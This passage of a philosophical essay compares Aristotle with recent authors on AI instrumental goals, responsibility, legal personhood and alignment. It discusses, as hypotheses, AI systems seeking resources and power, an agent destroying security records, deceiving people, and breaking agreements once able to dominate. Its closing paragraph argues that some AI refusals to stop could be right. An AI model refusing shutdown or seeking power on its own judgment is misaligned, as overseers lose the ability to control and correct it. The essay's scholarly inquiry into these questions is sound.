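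The comparison with a saw does not give the fourth step enough support. A saw must be hard, but it is the smith who recognizes this and hardens it. Similarly, if a task requires resources, a successful system must have them, but people could provide them. Whether the system learns to take them depends on what its training rewarded and whether taking them was possible during training. The argument also does not imply that a system would seek unlimited resources, since a task that needs ten hours of computing does not require a thousand.

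Fourie separates these tendencies from others that arise by accident. Aristotle discussed chance using cases like that of a man who goes to the market to shop and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Each had a reason to go, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, a user might ask an agent to delete old files when the company happens to keep its security records in a folder labeled "old". The agent would then destroy the evidence of what it had been doing, as a guilty person might, even though tidying up a disk doesn't require destroying evidence.

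If a tendency is necessary for an end, it should reappear in many settings where the system has that end, and people can weaken it by changing the end or the conditions. Fourie suggests, for example, making systems plan over shorter periods. An accidental tendency may vanish when someone renames a folder, but nobody can list every such coincidence in advance, so it makes more sense to limit what the system can reach and to keep backups.

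Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them. This is reasonable for systems that companies are determined to build, but it goes slightly further than the argument supports. Hypothetical necessity depends on the end, so giving up the end removes the necessity. For example, a company that does not need an agent to work unsupervised for a week can choose not to build one.

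Dung's profile is a better guide to this kind of danger than Aristotle's tests. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for seeking power, and holds that autonomy, efficacy and long-term planning make power-seeking more dangerous. None of these properties requires that anything appear good to the system. A low score does not guarantee safety, because people can misuse a system that does nothing by itself, and a system that can only produce text might still deceive the people who act on that text.

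A machine without desire would be less dangerous in some ways. Without spirit in Aristotle's sense, it would not take revenge on an engineer who had humiliated it, and without appetite, it would not fight to stay on because it enjoyed running. But it would also feel no pity or shame. Chai and Railton point out that evolution gave humans social feelings that often keep them from harming one another, and that AI systems have not gone through a comparable process.

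### Who answers for what a machine does

If a machine's ends really belong to people, as Popa argues, it seems to follow that people are responsible for what the machine does. That conclusion is sound for most present systems, but it does not depend on who has the ends. If a dog bites a visitor because its owner left the gate open, we hold the owner responsible even though the desire to bite was the dog's. So even if coding agents had desires, that would not excuse their developers and users.

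Aristotle's remarks on drunkenness help us think about responsibility when a machine does something nobody intended. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he mentions laws that double the penalty for an offense committed while drunk. The offender may not have known what he was doing, but it was in his power not to get drunk. Similarly, a company may be unable to foresee what its agent will do on a particular day, but it could have chosen not to release such an unpredictable agent.

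Chai and Railton consider a harder case, in which a self-driving car that passed every safety test causes an accident while the person in the driving seat is paying proper attention. They suggest that if nobody was at fault, it may make sense to hold the car's AI accountable. But the law often requires people to pay for harm that was not their fault, such as an injury caused by a dangerous animal they keep. The victim of the accident could receive compensation in the same way without anyone blaming the car.

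In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues that systems trained by reward could never truly deserve blame. His reason is the reward function, the rule that determines what earns reward. An agent that gets reward for cheese and none for grapes may end up with grapes by mistake. But if it knows where each path leads and makes no errors, it will always go for the cheese. The agent learns better routes to the cheese but never learns to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. In the same way, an agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, so it seems unfair to blame it.

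Sripada considers several possible solutions. Adding randomness makes the agent less predictable but gives it no more control. A second reward function could choose the first, but somebody would have to set the second. The designer could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it reason about what that is. But the designer could just as easily have rewarded it for doing whatever its selfish interests required, and a moral conclusion would then not motivate it.

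The argument fits some systems better than others. A language model normally receives no more rewards after its release, and the coin game showed that a trained system may pursue something that was not part of its reward function. Sripada could reply that someone else still gave the model the dispositions it now acts on. But this would make the argument much like an older one by Galen Strawson, which relies on a premise Sripada wanted to avoid, that nobody is responsible for an action unless they are also responsible for the preferences behind it.

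Sripada takes seriously the theory that humans also learn and choose by reward, and accepts that if it is true, no human is truly responsible either. Anyone who uses this argument to move blame from the machine to its developers must therefore show that developers are a different kind of agent. Sripada regards whether they are as an open question for science.

Aristotle faced a similar objection, that everyone pursues what appears good but nobody controls how things appear. He answered that how things appear to a person depends on character, and that people are partly responsible for their characters because they form them by acting. He compared this to throwing a stone, which a man cannot call back but did not have to throw. This answer is incomplete because it does not explain where the choices that form a character come from. It does give a reason to treat adults differently from today's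 language models, which did not choose to be trained.

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. AFP (2026) reported his view that the people who develop AI agents must clearly bear responsibility for what those agents do. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying that the decisive question about AI is "What purpose should it serve?" This is a question people ask about tools, and only people can answer it.

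The best case against this position starts from corporations. A company feels neither greed nor remorse, but courts fine it, break it up and make it honor its contracts. Chai and Railton argue that the law could treat AI agents in much the same way if they pursue goals, can follow or violate rules, and respond to gains and losses. List similarly argues that both companies and AI systems can have free will in a practical sense, if the best way to explain their behavior is to treat them as agents that choose between alternatives and control what they do. On this view, anyone who says an agent must have desire in Aristotle's sense is confusing being an agent with being an animal.

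This is a strong argument that legal accountability is possible without feeling. But penalties work on companies largely because people stand to lose by them. Shareholders lose money, and managers may lose their jobs. Chai and Railton reply that setbacks can act as punishment in an AI system's learning. That is true of a system that is still learning, but a penalty doesn't change a model whose training has finished unless its developers retrain it. Chai and Railton also admit that it can be hard to identify the offender, because one task may involve many agents and companies keep updating or replacing them.

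The comparison with corporations also partly supports the Pope's warning. One purpose of making a company a legal person is to protect its owners from its debts. If an AI agent became a legal person with few assets, its developer might gain the same protection, and the victims of an accident might get nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring insurance and keeping the developer liable as well. Legal personhood would then be a way to decide who pays, without showing that the machine deserved blame. List holds that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which free will in his sense does not guarantee.

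### Fitting a tool or forming what a system wants

"Alignment" usually means making AI systems do what people intend or what is right. If AI systems are tools, aligning one is like fitting a saw to its job. The maker asks what the saw is for, gives it the properties it needs, and adds a guard to protect the user's fingers. Fourie's recommendations are consistent with this view, since he wants people to shape a system's ends, limits and surroundings so that whatever it needs to succeed remains acceptable.

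Chai and Railton object that a tool that fits its user perfectly will serve a malicious user just as well. They compare AI systems to children, whom we do not raise simply to obey. From the age of three or four, children in many cultures begin to resist requests from adults that seem to them harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton want AI systems to develop similar independence through an "upbringing" in which they practice applying basic principles against harm, coercion and deception.

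This is close to Aristotle's view of upbringing, except that his depends on pleasure and pain. Without them, a language model could acquire reliable habits but could not come to enjoy acting well. The habits may be enough for many purposes. A model that consistently refuses to help a poisoner is useful whether or not it cares about the victim. But in situations unlike any in its training, the model might have only a pattern that no longer fits, while a person who cared about the victim would have a reason to work out what to do.

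Chai and Railton also hope that AI agents will have reasons of their own to cooperate. Whatever their goals, these agents will need freedom, security and resources, and a society with shared rules can protect all three. Researchers who study instrumental goals worry about largely the same needs. A system that needs resources has a reason to keep agreements while cooperation is the best way to get those resources, but it has a reason to break the agreements once it can take what it needs. Chai and Railton answer that other AI agents would also want to stop any one system from dominating. That might happen, but only if the other agents are strong enough and don't side with that system.

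The two approaches differ most clearly over orders to stop. A saw that kept running after its user switched it off would be defective. A well-brought-up adult usually stops when told to, but may refuse if stopping would leave someone to drown. Developers who treat a model as a tool will count every refusal to stop as a fault, while those who try to form its character must accept that some refusals could be right, and must be able to tell these from refusals that only protect an unfinished task. If the model has desires, its developers are also deciding what it will enjoy and suffer from, so they would have to consider its good as well as its usefulness.
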